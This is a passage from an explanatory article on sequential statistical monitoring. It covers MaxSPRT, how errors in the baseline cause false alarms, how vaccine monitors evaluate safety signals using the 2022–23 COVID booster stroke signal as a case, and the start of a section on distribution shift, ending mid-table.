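where σ is the standard deviation and ρ is a constant fixed in advance. The 12 errors in the table average 1.6 points. With ρ at 10, the interval is −0.5 to 3.6. An ordinary 95% interval would be 0.5 to 2.7, which excludes zero. The confidence sequence is nearly twice as wide because it has to hold at every week. It still includes zero although the e-process in the table has signaled, because that e-process bet on a 2-point overprediction and was close to right.

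### The maximized sequential probability ratio test

Some errors are easier to monitor as counts. Suppose the company counts large misses, days when the forecast is more than 15% too high, and its records suggest there should be two a month. Vaccine monitors count medical events after vaccination in a similar way. They commonly use the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which Kulldorff and Silva (2015) describe in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*. More recently, *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied the test monthly.

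Wald's test requires a specific alternative, such as a doubled rate. MaxSPRT uses whichever higher rate fits the data best. Its inputs are the expected number of events at each time, μ, the false-alarm rate, and a maximum length T, also measured in expected events. It assumes that the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for independent events that occur at a known rate. If c is the number of events observed so far, the statistic when c is above μ is

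(μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

and otherwise it is zero. The company recalculates it as events arrive, and signals if it reaches a critical value. If μ reaches T first, monitoring ends without a signal. The guarantee is a total false-alarm probability of 5% over the whole period, as long as μ is correct.

With 20 events observed and 10 expected, the statistic is −10 + 20 ln 2, or about 3.86. Whether this is a signal depends on how long the company planned to monitor. Kulldorff and Silva's critical value is 3.63 for T = 20, so the company would signal, but it is 3.91 for T = 80, so the company would not.

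MaxSPRT can signal after a single event if the event comes early enough. For T = 20, the first large miss triggers a signal if it occurs when only about 0.01 large misses were expected. Kulldorff and Silva recommend waiting for at least four events, which lets the analyst lower the critical value. When events occur at twice the expected rate and T = 20, requiring three events raises power from 92.1% to 93.6% and shortens the average time to a signal from 6.96 to 6.62 expected events.

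### When the baseline is wrong

All four methods control false alarms only if the baseline is right. Suppose a stormy winter produces 1.5 times as many large misses as the company assumed, although the model has not changed. On average c is then 1.5μ, and the statistic is

μ(1 − 1.5 + 1.5 ln 1.5) = 0.108μ

The statistic grows by about 0.108 for each expected event, so it passes 3.5 near 32 expected events and 3.77, the critical value for T = 40, near 35. A smaller error in the baseline takes longer to cause a false alarm, but the statistic still grows without limit.

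| True rate divided by assumed rate | Growth per expected event | Expected events to reach 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.005 | 723 |
| 1.2 | 0.019 | 186 |
| 1.5 | 0.108 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.386 | 9 |

These figures describe the average path, and random variation often carries the statistic over the limit sooner. Kulldorff and Silva calculated how often MaxSPRT detects a product that multiplies risk by 1.5. For a sound model in this stormy winter, those detection rates are false-alarm rates of 45% for T = 20, 80% for T = 50 and 98% for T = 100, instead of the intended 5%. Longer monitoring makes the problem worse, just as more data from one season made the naive test worse.

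The other methods fail in the same way. A regime effect of half a standard deviation cuts CUSUM's average time to an alarm from 465 weeks to 38. An e-process also grows, because its null hypothesis of zero average error is false that winter.

Vaccine data confirm that correcting for repeated testing is not enough to prevent false alarms. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) studied medical outcomes that the 2009 swine flu vaccine was not believed to cause. They tested monthly for nine months, using the previous year's rates as the baseline. Ordinary tests gave false alarms for 28.0% of the outcomes. MaxSPRT, which corrects for repeated testing, reduced this only to 18.3%, but adding a calibration based on the errors for these outcomes reduced it to 5.4%. Comparing vaccinated people with themselves at other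 times helped more than MaxSPRT did, as even ordinary tests then gave false alarms for only 4.3% of the outcomes.

### What each remedy costs in delay

The company can try to correct the baseline or make the test more tolerant of errors in it. To compare the delays, suppose that a flaw doubles the rate of large misses and that a statistic of 3.5 counts as a signal. With a correct, fixed baseline, the statistic's average path reaches 3.5 after 9 expected events, or about four and a half months at two events a month. The next table shows how much longer each alternative takes. The exact critical values differ slightly between methods.

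| Baseline or null hypothesis | Expected events to reach 3.5 | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Correct seasonal or risk-adjusted baseline | 9 | None |
| Baseline estimated from 50 past events | 12 | 1 month |
| Baseline estimated from 20 past events | 21 | 6 months |
| Tolerance of 1.2 times the baseline | 16 | 3 months |
| Tolerance of 1.5 times the baseline | 46 | 19 months |
| Baseline set 1.5 times too high | 46 | 19 months |

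If winters normally have 1.5 times as many large misses, the company can use a seasonal baseline of three a month in winter instead of two. This doesn't delay detection if the 1.5 figure is right. But if the figure comes from one unusually bad winter, the baseline will be too high in ordinary winters, and a doubling in the rate of large misses will take about five times as long to detect. A baseline taken from the model's own past winters would also include any conditional bias the model already had, so the test could not detect that bias.

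MaxSPRT treats the baseline as known exactly. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) describes a conditional version that treats both the past and the new counts as uncertain. Monitors prefer this version when the historical group is less than five times as large as the group under surveillance. It can greatly delay detection when the history is short. With only 10 past events, the average path of the test statistic never reaches 3.5, even if the event rate has doubled and monitoring continues indefinitely.

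This allowance covers random variation in the past counts but not real differences between seasons. If seasonal rates typically vary by about 30%, roughly one season in eleven will have a rate at least 1.5 times the usual one.

To allow for those differences, the company can again count each season as one observation. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) does this for clustered data, updating its tests by cluster instead of by individual observation. If season averages vary by 2 points and the model has a 2-point bias, the logarithm of an e-process that bets on that bias grows by an average of 0.5 per season. The e-process therefore needs about six seasons, or a year and a half, to reach 20, compared with a few weeks for a test that ignores the regime effect.

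**Risk-adjusted charts.** Surgeons who treat sicker patients should expect more deaths, so hospitals use CUSUM charts that allow for each patient's risk. If p is a patient's expected probability of death and R is the increase in the odds of death that the chart should detect, a death adds

ln(R/(1 − p + Rp))

and a survival adds ln(1/(1 − p + Rp)), which is negative. With R = 2, the death of a patient with a 5% risk adds 0.64, while the death of a patient with a 30% risk adds 0.43. The grid company could do the same by giving each day a probability of a large miss based on its temperature, wind and whether it is a holiday.

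In an example from Steiner and Woodall's *Debate* (2016), a limit of 2.9 produces a false alarm about every 1,300 patients when the expected death rate is 5%. Small changes are slow to detect. When the death rate in their simulations rose from 10% to 12.5% after patient 100, only 12% of charts were above the limit after another 100 patients.

Risk adjustment adds no delay in the table only because the risk model there is correct. If the grid company's risk model wrongly attributes half of the extra misses to the weather, the expected number of misses will be 1.5 times the usual number, and the chart will take as long to signal as one with a baseline set 1.5 times too high. The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of cases. According to *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, it can differ significantly between patient populations, so a hospital may need to recalculate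 its limit when its patient mix changes.

The company can add a tolerance by changing the null hypothesis from "the rate equals the baseline" to "the rate is at most r₀ times the baseline". With r₀ at 1.5, a winter with 1.5 times as many misses causes a false alarm at most 5% of the time. However, the test will rarely detect a flaw that raises the rate by 30%, and it will need 46 expected events instead of 9 to detect a doubling. The tolerance delays detection less for larger flaws. Detecting a tripled rate takes 6 expected events instead of about 3.

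Shin and colleagues used a similar gap to monitor the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, over several seasons. They treated an average margin of −1 or lower as no change and looked for an average above 1. They set the method to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms. It raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. Choosing a tolerance is partly a business decision because it determines which errors the company will leave uncorrected.

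### Resetting after an alarm

Analysts usually investigate a CUSUM signal and then reset the sum to zero. If they don't, old evidence can keep the alarm on. In one of Steiner and Woodall's simulations, the death rate was 10% except for six deaths in a row just before patient 100. Those deaths added 3.6 to each chart, and the limit was 3.4, so every chart signaled. Fifty patients later, 37% of the charts were still above the limit. After a reset, another signal would have been very unlikely.

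Resetting the CUSUM therefore makes the next alarm informative. A lasting shift of one standard deviation would trigger a second alarm after about 10 weeks, whereas a sound model under normal conditions would take 465 weeks on average. Starting the sum at half the limit instead of zero shortens the time to detect the shift to 6.4 weeks, but the time to a false alarm only to 430. A second alarm in the same winter adds little evidence of persistent bias, though, because both alarms share that winter's regime effect. The company learns more by resetting when the next season begins.

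With e-processes, the company can keep the earlier evidence by multiplying the results of successive runs. Suppose the first winter ends at 33 and the next season, starting again from 1, ends at 0.7. The product is 23, which is still above 20. This is valid evidence against the average error having been zero throughout, but all of it comes from the first winter. To check whether the bias persisted, the company should look at the second run alone, which slightly favors no bias.

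Resetting a chart can also bring back the problem of repeated looks. Each new 5% test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so five tests in a row have a 23% chance of at least one. Silva and Maro report that some vaccine monitors restarted their tests as if they had used up none of the permitted false-alarm probability, and call this unsatisfactory. The monitors were dealing with revisions to past data, which can undo a signal. In one example, all four adverse events fell within the period of suspected risk after vaccination, which would happen by chance about 1.2% of the time. If a revision moves one event outside that period, the probability rises to 11%. A grid company that receives corrected meter readings has the same problem and should check whether an alarm survives the correction before it resets the chart.

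## How do drug and vaccine monitors check whether a signal is real?

Health agencies that run sequential tests on new vaccines treat a signal as a reason to investigate. *Vaccine safety signal detection and evaluation* (Su, 2025) describes how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does this. Analysts detect signals with a fast comparison that may be biased, then try to verify them or rule them out with a slower one that is less prone to bias. A verified signal can lead to research on how the vaccine causes harm, and to public warnings or regulatory action.

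Monitors first look for ordinary explanations. *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update* (Shimabukuro, 2023) describes how analysts look for data errors and late-arriving records, then repeat the test with other comparators, which are the groups or periods they compare recently vaccinated people against. They also check whether the events cluster on certain days after vaccination or come mostly from one hospital system or subgroup, and they read medical charts to confirm the diagnoses.

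*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes a signal that analysts verified, from the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), a network of US health care organizations that share data with the CDC. Children who received a new combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox had about twice as many seizures as children who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection (rate ratio 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). The excess peaked 7 to 10 days after vaccination, and earlier VSD research had linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to seizures. Further analyses supported the finding, and the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children.

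Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 18 studies that monitored vaccines in near real time. Only six followed up with a more rigorous study design.

### Spontaneous reports

Some concerns begin with spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and others send in voluntarily. In the United States, vaccine reports go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). By July 1999, these reports suggested that a new rotavirus vaccine might cause intussusception, a folding of the bowel that can block it. Formal studies later found that infants had more than 20 times the usual risk 3 to 14 days after vaccination, according to Davis.

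Spontaneous reports are a poor guide to how common an event is, because most events go unreported. In the three weeks after Pfizer's 2022–23 COVID-19 booster, past rates implied about 4,993 strokes or brief stroke-like attacks among recipients aged 65 and over. Shimabukuro lists 60 reports, including nine that reviewers had not yet confirmed. This low count is not evidence of safety, because if the vaccine had doubled the number of strokes and people had reported the same share of them, there would still have been only about 120 reports.

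Analysts therefore compare an event's share of reports across vaccines. Suppose 1 in 20,000 of all reports mentions an event, and a new vaccine has 2,000 reports. The expected number of reports of that event is then 0.1. If there are three, the observed-to-expected ratio is 30, which is alarming but based on only three reports. One common form of shrinkage adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts, which lowers the ratio to 3.5/0.6, or 5.8. With 300 reports observed and 10 expected, the same adjustment lowers the ratio only from 30 to 28.6.

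Shrinkage reduces false alarms from small counts but not from publicity. If news coverage leads doctors to report more blood clots after one vaccine, the ratio will rise even if the risk does not. Gandhi and colleagues warn that media attention can distort early monitoring, and that the first people to receive a vaccine tend to be at higher risk of the outcomes under study. In one study they reviewed, early monitoring of a shingles vaccine signaled a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the increase did not last.

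*Non-parametric Bayesian mixture model to study adverse events of COVID-19 vaccines* (2023) addresses over-reporting by using 36 events that no vaccine is known to cause. Without reporting bias, their odds ratios should center on 1. Over-reporting shifts that center higher, so the method looks for signals by comparing an event's odds ratio with those of the 36 events rather than with 1.

### Historical rates

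Health records solve part of the reporting problem, because they show how many people received the vaccine and how many became ill. Analysts still need a comparator to estimate how many would have become ill without the vaccine. The three main comparators differ in which regime effects they remove.

| Comparator | Who is compared with whom | What cancels | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates | Vaccinated people now with a population in earlier years | The usual seasonal pattern, if analysts match the months | Unusual conditions this year, changes in recording, differences between vaccinated people and others |
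| Concurrent vaccinated | Recently vaccinated people with people vaccinated earlier, on the same date | Season, epidemics and recording changes that affect both groups equally | Differences between early and late recipients, an unusual rate in the comparison period |
| Self-controlled | The days after vaccination with other days in the same person's life | Fixed traits, such as sex and long-term health | Season, unless analysts adjust for it, and illnesses that change when people get vaccinated |

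Historical rates let monitors start quickly and give them a large comparison group, which helps with rare events. Gandhi and colleagues found that 78% of the studies they reviewed used historical rates. But rates from a past year don't include the present year's regime effect. Lai, Arshad and colleagues (2022) note in *Current Approaches to Vaccine Safety Using Observational Data* that this is a particular concern for COVID-19 vaccines, because people saw doctors much less often during pandemic restrictions than before.

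A trend in the records can reverse a result, as it did in an early test of the VSD's monitoring method. Davis and colleagues replayed old data to see whether weekly monitoring would have detected known risks. They expected the older whole-cell pertussis vaccine to cause more seizures than the acellular vaccine that replaced it, but the older vaccine appeared to cause fewer. Recorded seizures had been rising, most likely because the health plans had improved their data collection, so the records were more complete when the newer vaccine was in use. Once the analysts controlled for the trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

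For example, suppose the newer vaccine causes 30% fewer seizures than the old one, but clinics now record twice the share of seizures that they used to. The recorded rate would be 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times the old one, so the safer vaccine would appear 40% more dangerous.

Historical rates can also hide a real risk. Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, describe a study of the 2014–15 flu season in which a self-controlled analysis signaled an increase in seizures but the historical comparison did not, possibly because the previous season's vaccine had caused some of the seizures in the historical rate. Similarly, a grid company that takes its baseline from a biased model's past errors can miss the bias because the baseline already includes it.

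The method has also had successes. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* replayed the country's vaccination campaign month by month, using rates from 2018 and 2019. The monitoring would have signaled anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in April 2021 and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in September 2021, both before the Korean authorities took safety measures. The authorities had considered anaphylaxis a vaccine risk before the campaign began, but they recognized the link with myocarditis only after the campaign had started. The test did not signal for an inflammation of the colon, chosen because vaccines are not thought to cause it. However, one such outcome is a weak check, and studies with many of them have found far more false alarms.

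### Concurrent and self-controlled comparisons

The VSD has compared vaccinated people with each other since 2020. Suppose a stroke occurs on November 3. Analysts compare that day's stroke rate among people vaccinated 1 to 21 days earlier, the risk interval, with the rate among people in a later comparison interval. Someone vaccinated on October 30, four days earlier, is in the first group, and someone vaccinated on September 20, 44 days earlier, is in the second. Analysts match the groups on age, sex, race or ethnicity, and location.

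Both groups experience the same weather and flu wave on November 3. In the error model used earlier, they share the same r, so it cancels when analysts compare them. However, a regime can affect the two groups differently if, for example, people who hurry to get a vaccine are more fragile than those who wait. The comparison also assumes that the later interval represents normal risk. If few people happen to have strokes in that interval, the rate ratio will rise even without extra strokes soon after vaccination.

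A self-controlled case series uses only people who had the event. For each person, analysts compare the event rate in the risk interval with the rate on other days. A lifelong smoker has a high risk on all of those days, so smoking does not bias the comparison. Season can bias it, because most people receive flu and COVID-19 vaccines at about the same time of year. If strokes become more common in January and most risk intervals fall in October, an analysis that does not adjust for season will make the vaccine look safer than it is.

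People rarely get vaccinated just after a serious illness, so analysts often exclude the 30 days before vaccination. Including those days would artificially lower the comparison event rate and make the vaccine look more dangerous. Analysts also have to wait until follow-up is complete, so the VSD uses this design to evaluate signals and the concurrent comparison to find them.

### How often historical comparisons give false alarms

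Researchers can measure a method's false-alarm rate with negative controls, which are outcomes that the vaccine is not believed to cause. These controls work like the placebo check described earlier, in which a company tests for the effect of a model change that never happened. If a method flags many negative controls, something other than the vaccine is producing those signals.

Li and colleagues applied historical comparisons to 93 negative controls in four large US databases. They studied vaccines against swine flu, seasonal flu, shingles and human papillomavirus (HPV). The method flagged 20 to 100% of the controls it could assess, depending on the database, vaccine and adjustments. The expected rate was 5%. The rate reached 100% for the swine flu and seasonal flu vaccines in one database of electronic health records.

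Adjusting for age and sex helped only sometimes, and 12 of 13 adjusted analyses still flagged at least 40% of the controls. The researchers also tried measuring the historical rate after a random visit to a doctor, since people who get vaccinated are in contact with the health system. For the swine flu vaccine, this cut the false alarm rate from 100% to 50% in one database but raised it from 50% to 80% in another. Combining both adjustments cut the false alarm rate for the HPV vaccine from 70% to 30% in a database of private insurance claims.

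Li and colleagues added simulated cases to the negative controls to create risks of 1.5, 2 and 4 times normal, and the historical comparisons missed at most 20% of these effects. But a test that flags nearly everything will also flag most real effects, so this result is weak support for using the method's signals alone.

Comparing cases after vaccination with past rates can produce a false signal. In *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022) looked for bruised toes, which the vaccine presumably does not cause, in the 28 days after 156,467 swine flu vaccinations. The previous year's rate implied 3.4 cases, but there were 14, a clear signal with a rate ratio of 4.08. A self-controlled analysis of the same database, which compares each person with themselves at other times, gave a ratio of 1.07, with an interval of 0.59 to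 1.81. The researchers think vaccinated people were more prone to health problems of many kinds, a difference that the self-controlled analysis would largely remove.

### Empirical calibration

Negative controls can also correct a test. Empirical calibration uses them to estimate how wrong a method tends to be, then requires a new result to stand out from those errors. Schuemie and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2023 study of the swine flu vaccine. The false-alarm rates given earlier come from the same study.

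They first chose 93 negative controls that were about as common and severe as suspected vaccine harms, and clinical experts reviewed the list. They then estimated a rate ratio for every control they could, using the same data and method they would use for a suspected harm. The true ratio for each control should be 1, so its logarithm should be 0. The estimated logarithms differ from 0 partly because of sampling noise, which each estimate's standard error measures, and partly because of systematic error.

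Next, they fitted a bell curve to the systematic errors. The curve's mean, here called the average bias, is above zero if the estimates tend to be too high. Its standard deviation, here called the spread, is large if the estimates vary more than their standard errors can explain.

The last step is to adjust the test for the outcome of interest. An ordinary test divides the logarithm of the rate ratio by its standard error, s. The calibrated test uses

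z = (log rate ratio − average bias) / √(spread² + s²)

Suppose the average bias and the spread are both 0.2, and a new outcome has a rate ratio of 1.6 with a standard error of 0.2. The logarithm of 1.6 is 0.47, so the ordinary z is 2.35 and the one-sided p-value is 0.009. The calibrated z is 0.27/0.28, or 0.95, and the p-value is 0.17. The evidence is much weaker after calibration because errors of this size are fairly common with this method.

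The spread acts like the regime variance σ₀² in the earlier formulas. Adding patients reduces s but not the spread, so even with unlimited data the observed ratio in this example must exceed 1.70 to be significant. The true ratio would have to be about 1.64 for the test to have 80% power. A comparator with a smaller spread would help more than a larger database.

For repeated testing, Schuemie and colleagues raise the threshold of MaxSPRT, the sequential test described earlier. They simulate many monitoring periods with no real effect, multiplying the expected number of events in each by a random error drawn from the fitted curve. They then set the threshold so that at most 5% of these simulations produce a signal. They refit the curve each month with the new data, so the threshold changes over time.

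The table gives the share of negative controls that signaled during nine months of swine flu vaccinations. For each control, the researchers fitted the curve to the other controls, so that its own error did not affect its test.

| Method | Historical rates | Self-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

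For historical rates, calibration alone reduced false alarms more than MaxSPRT alone did. In the self-controlled column, 4.3% and 5.4% differ by one false alarm among 93 controls.

Calibration can reduce a test's power to detect real effects. Schuemie and colleagues could not measure this loss in the real data, which included no known vaccine harms, so they simulated some. Calibration often caused the test to miss more real effects when the method had systematic error, but made little difference when it had none. In their 2022 comparison of methods, which also used simulated harms, the self-controlled case series was quickest to detect small effects after calibration, while historical rates did well when the vaccine quadrupled the risk. Few methods detected 80% of the harms during the study period, so the researchers measured the time to detect half of them.

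These power estimates assume that a method's bias is the same for harmful and harmless outcomes. Calibration itself assumes that the bias for a new outcome comes from the same distribution as the biases for the controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this assumption "a leap of faith", but a smaller one than assuming no bias at all. *Negative controls and how to use them* (2026), a guidance paper, says it is impossible to test whether a control shares the bias of the outcome under study.

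The timing of the bias also matters. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* considers a study of acute pancreatitis after COVID-19 vaccination. If crowded hospitals delay diagnoses, a useful control must be a condition whose diagnosis is subject to the same delay in the same weeks. Fractures might work because they also cause severe symptoms and send people to the hospital, but a mild condition that people can ignore would be a poor control. A large set of controls therefore gives limited protection if a regime affects the suspected harm but few of the controls.

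When the fitted errors are large, researchers can reject the comparison instead of correcting it. *Objective study validity diagnostics* (2025) describes using the same error distribution to check whether a study design is valid. Researchers then don't have to rely on a correction larger than the effect they hope to find.

### When earlier records change

A signal can also be false because the records were incomplete or wrong when analysts tested them. Hospitals correct diagnoses and insurers audit claims, so events can disappear or move into a different comparison period. In October 2026, Silva and Maro proposed a way to plan for such changes. The earlier example, in which moving one of four events erased a signal, came from them.

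An alpha-spending plan sets how much of the permitted false-alarm probability a monitor uses at each test. In Silva and Maro's robust version, the analyst decides in advance how many events might be wrong, then makes the threshold strict enough to keep the total false-alarm probability at 5% despite those errors. The analyst also extends the maximum length of monitoring to maintain power. If the analyst allows for two events wrongly counted in the vaccinated group, a test that would normally signal at 16 events needs 18.

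Their simulations compared a vaccinated group with an equally large unvaccinated group. With three misclassified events and no allowance, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate gave false alarms in 18.2% of runs. An allowance of three reduced this to 4.1%. But if the vaccine doubles the risk and the records are correct, the allowance delays the signal from an average of 53 events to 78.

In an example with real data, 16 of the first 20 events were in the treatment group, the minimum for a signal under the ordinary plan. An allowance of one event raised the threshold to 17, so there was no signal at the first test. The product was already known to cause the harm, so in this case the allowance would only have delayed a correct warning. Silva and Maro suggest basing the allowance on how much a data source has changed in the past. The method accounts for a limited number of counting errors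 but not for a biased comparator.

### The stroke signal of 2022–23

In autumn 2022, Americans began receiving "bivalent" COVID-19 boosters, which targeted the original virus and newer variants. The VSD tested 23 outcomes every week, comparing days 1 to 21 after vaccination with days 22 to 42. It found a signal for ischemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to the brain, among people aged 65 and over who received Pfizer's booster. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced the signal on January 13, 2023.

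By April 8, 2023, the rate ratio had fallen from 1.92 to 1.26 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.60), and the result had not met the signal threshold for ten weeks. Some decline was likely even if the risk was real, because tests tend to signal when chance has pushed the estimate up. The number of tests also made a false alarm more likely. With 23 outcomes, two vaccines and two age groups, there would be 92 tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 60%.

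Shimabukuro reports that analysts then compared recipients of Pfizer's booster with people who were eligible for a booster but had not had one instead. The ratio was 1.01, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.19. They also found fewer strokes than expected in days 22 to 42, the original comparison interval. This supports the view that an unusually low comparison rate caused much of the signal. It is not conclusive, because people who choose a booster may be healthier than those who don't, which would lower the new ratio.

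Analysts also looked at flu vaccines, which many people received on the same day. Among people who had a high-dose flu vaccine or one with an added immune booster, there were 43 strokes in the risk interval and 27 in the comparison interval, a ratio of 1.59 (0.99 to 2.61). Among those who had no flu vaccine that day, the ratio was 1.08 (0.82 to 1.42). The difference suggested a possible interaction, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely, and the analysts had split the data only after seeing the signal.

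### Later seasons and follow-up studies

If Pfizer's vaccine caused strokes in older people every year, the same signal should tend to return. According to Su, the VSD found stroke signals in 2023–24, but in people aged 65 and over who received Moderna's vaccine and in people aged 50 to 64 who received Pfizer's. There was no signal in 2024–25 or in the two seasons before 2022–23. This pattern fits chance or changing conditions better than a stable effect in one group. The evidence is limited because manufacturers updated the vaccines each year, so each season's data cover a somewhat different product.

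The self-controlled studies addressed the question more directly. *Ischemic stroke after bivalent mRNA COVID-19 vaccination and influenza vaccination*, from 2026, covered eight VSD sites, more than 6.8 million people and 6,510 first-ever strokes in the 2022–23 season. It found no significant increase after Pfizer's booster, the flu vaccine or both on the same day. Su gives separate VSD results for people aged 65 and over, and results from an FDA study of 2023–24 data on about 7.6 million people in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people.

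The next table adds a power calculation based on the width of each interval. It gives the probability that each analysis would have found a significant increase if the true ratio had been 1.26, the VSD's last estimate for the original signal. All the results are for days 1 to 21, except possibly the Medicare results, for which Su does not state the risk interval.

| Group and season | Source | Rate ratio (interval) | Power at 1.26 |
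|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer alone, 12 and over, 2022–23 | Eight-site study | 0.94 (0.63–1.41) | 20% |
| Pfizer and flu, 12 and over, 2022–23 | Eight-site study | 1.15 (0.88–1.49) | 41% |
| Pfizer alone, 65 and over, 2022–23 | Su, VSD | 0.85 (0.53–1.37) | 16% |
| Pfizer and flu, 65 and over, 2022–23 | Su, VSD | 1.25 (0.94–1.68) | 34% |
| Moderna alone, 65 and over, 2023–24 | Su, VSD | 1.94 (0.60–6.30) | 6% |
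| Pfizer, 65 and over, 2023–24 | Su, Medicare | 1.03 (0.91–1.17) | 98% |
| Moderna, 65 and over, 2023–24 | Su, Medicare | 0.96 (0.85–1.10) | 98% |

All intervals are 95% except the Medicare ones, which are 99%. The first four rows come from the same network and season, so they are not four independent confirmations.

Medicare data from 2022–23 also showed no significant increase in stroke risk overall. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (2024) reports that FDA researchers compared days 1 to 21 and 22 to 42 after vaccination with days 43 to 90. The exceptions were among people who also received a high-dose or immune-boosted flu vaccine. For this group, U.S. Pharmacist's *no significant stroke risk after bivalent vaccines in older adults* gives a ratio of 1.20 (1.01 to 1.42) for non-bleeding strokes in days 22 to 42 after Pfizer's booster. The ratio for brief stroke-like attacks was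 1.35 (1.06 to 1.74) in days 1 to 21 after Moderna's.

The Pfizer exception is poor support for the original signal because the two excesses occurred in different periods. The VSD found an excess in the first three weeks relative to days 22 to 42, while the Medicare excess was in days 22 to 42. The VSD analysts, however, had found unusually few strokes in those later weeks. If the vaccines had raised the risk then, the VSD's comparison would have understated any earlier increase. A few significant results are also likely by chance when several vaccines, outcomes, intervals and subgroups are tested.

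### "Not confirmed" and "shown to be absent"

Su concludes that follow-up studies "have not confirmed an increased risk of ischemic stroke." This is accurate for all the signals, but the evidence against some is stronger than the evidence against others. To show that a risk is absent for practical purposes, researchers have to state the smallest increase that would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

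If that increase is 20%, both 2023–24 Medicare results in the table meet the standard, because their upper limits are 17% and 10%. They are strong evidence against a 20% increase in people aged 65 and over that season, including the Moderna recipients in whom the VSD had found a signal. The VSD's follow-up of those recipients was nearly uninformative, because its interval extended from a 40% reduction to a sixfold increase.

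None of the 2022–23 results in the table meets the standard. The estimate for older people who received Pfizer's booster and a flu vaccine together was 1.25, almost the same as the 1.26 that remained of the original signal. It was not statistically significant, but the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that size. There is even less evidence for people aged 50 to 64, the other group with a signal in 2023–24. Medicare's results were for people 65 and over, and the VSD reported only on the wider group aged 12 to 64. The VSD's ratio for Pfizer's vaccine alone in that wider group was 0.60, with an interval of 0.08 to 4.64.

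A result can also lose statistical significance without the estimate falling. *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination* (2024) examined 4,933 strokes in one large health system and found no increase within 21 days. Over 42 days, people under 65 who received Pfizer's booster and a flu vaccine together had a ratio of 2.13 (1.01 to 4.46). When researchers read the charts and kept only confirmed strokes, the ratio rose to 2.34, but the interval widened to include 1 (0.97 to 5.65), which made the finding less certain without refuting it.

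Another objection is that the monitoring missed strokes. *Incidence of ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination* (Sharff, Tandy and colleagues, 2024) repeated the VSD's protocol on patients of Kaiser Permanente Northwest, a VSD member. In a preliminary version of the study, physicians reviewed the possible cases among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's booster. They confirmed 37.1 strokes or brief stroke-like attacks per 100,000 people within 21 days, about 50% more than the 24.6 the VSD had reported. The interval around the new estimate, 19.8 to 63.5, includes the VSD's figure, so the difference could be due to chance. But 79% of the patients with strokes had gone to hospitals outside the organization, and the researchers thought that slow insurance claims from those hospitals probably explained the gap.

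Missing strokes would make the absolute risk look too low but might not change the rate ratio. If the records omit a third of strokes in both the risk and comparison intervals, the ratio stays the same, though the study loses power. The VSD compares people on the same calendar date, so late claims should affect both groups about equally. A self-controlled study that began too early would miss more strokes from the later comparison days, which would make the vaccine look more dangerous.

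The VSD's case definition also deliberately excluded strokes in people with an earlier stroke, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots), or COVID-19 in the previous 30 days. Excluding strokes with other likely causes makes the comparison cleaner, but it also means that the VSD's monitoring could not show whether the vaccine was safe for people with those conditions, many of whom already have a high risk of stroke.

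## How can a failing model be told from changed inputs?

A model that starts to receive harder cases can look as if it is failing. Harder cases and a failing model both raise the overall error rate, so an analyst has to find out what changed.

### Three kinds of change

A distribution shift is a change in the data that a deployed model encounters. There are three basic kinds:

- A **change in inputs**, or covariate shift, alters how often the model sees each kind of input, but the same input still leads to the same outcomes. For example, a power grid may gain more homes with solar panels.
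- A **change in outcome frequencies**, or label shift, makes some outcomes more common, but the inputs that accompany each outcome stay the same. In flu season, more patients have flu, but their symptoms are the usual ones.
- A **change in the relation between inputs and outcomes**, or concept drift, means that the same input now leads to different outcomes. During an energy-saving campaign, a home may use less electricity than before at the same temperature.

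Kinds of shift can overlap. Suppose 60% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If 5% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 24% chance of having it. If the share with flu rises to 20%, that chance rises to 60%. Flu patients have a fever as often as before, but a model that learned the 24% figure will now underestimate the chance of flu. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) adds that a mutation or a partly effective vaccine may also change the symptoms, so that neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds.

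The kind of change does not determine how long it will last. The falls in French electricity demand in 2020 and 2022 were both changes in the relation between the model's inputs and demand, but only the second lasted. A change in inputs can also be permanent.

### Reweighting to the old mix

Suppose a grid company uses a model to predict each home's daily demand, and counts any forecast more than 15% off as a large miss. Solar output depends on passing clouds, so demand is harder to predict for homes with panels.

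| | Large misses | Share of forecasts before | Share of forecasts now |
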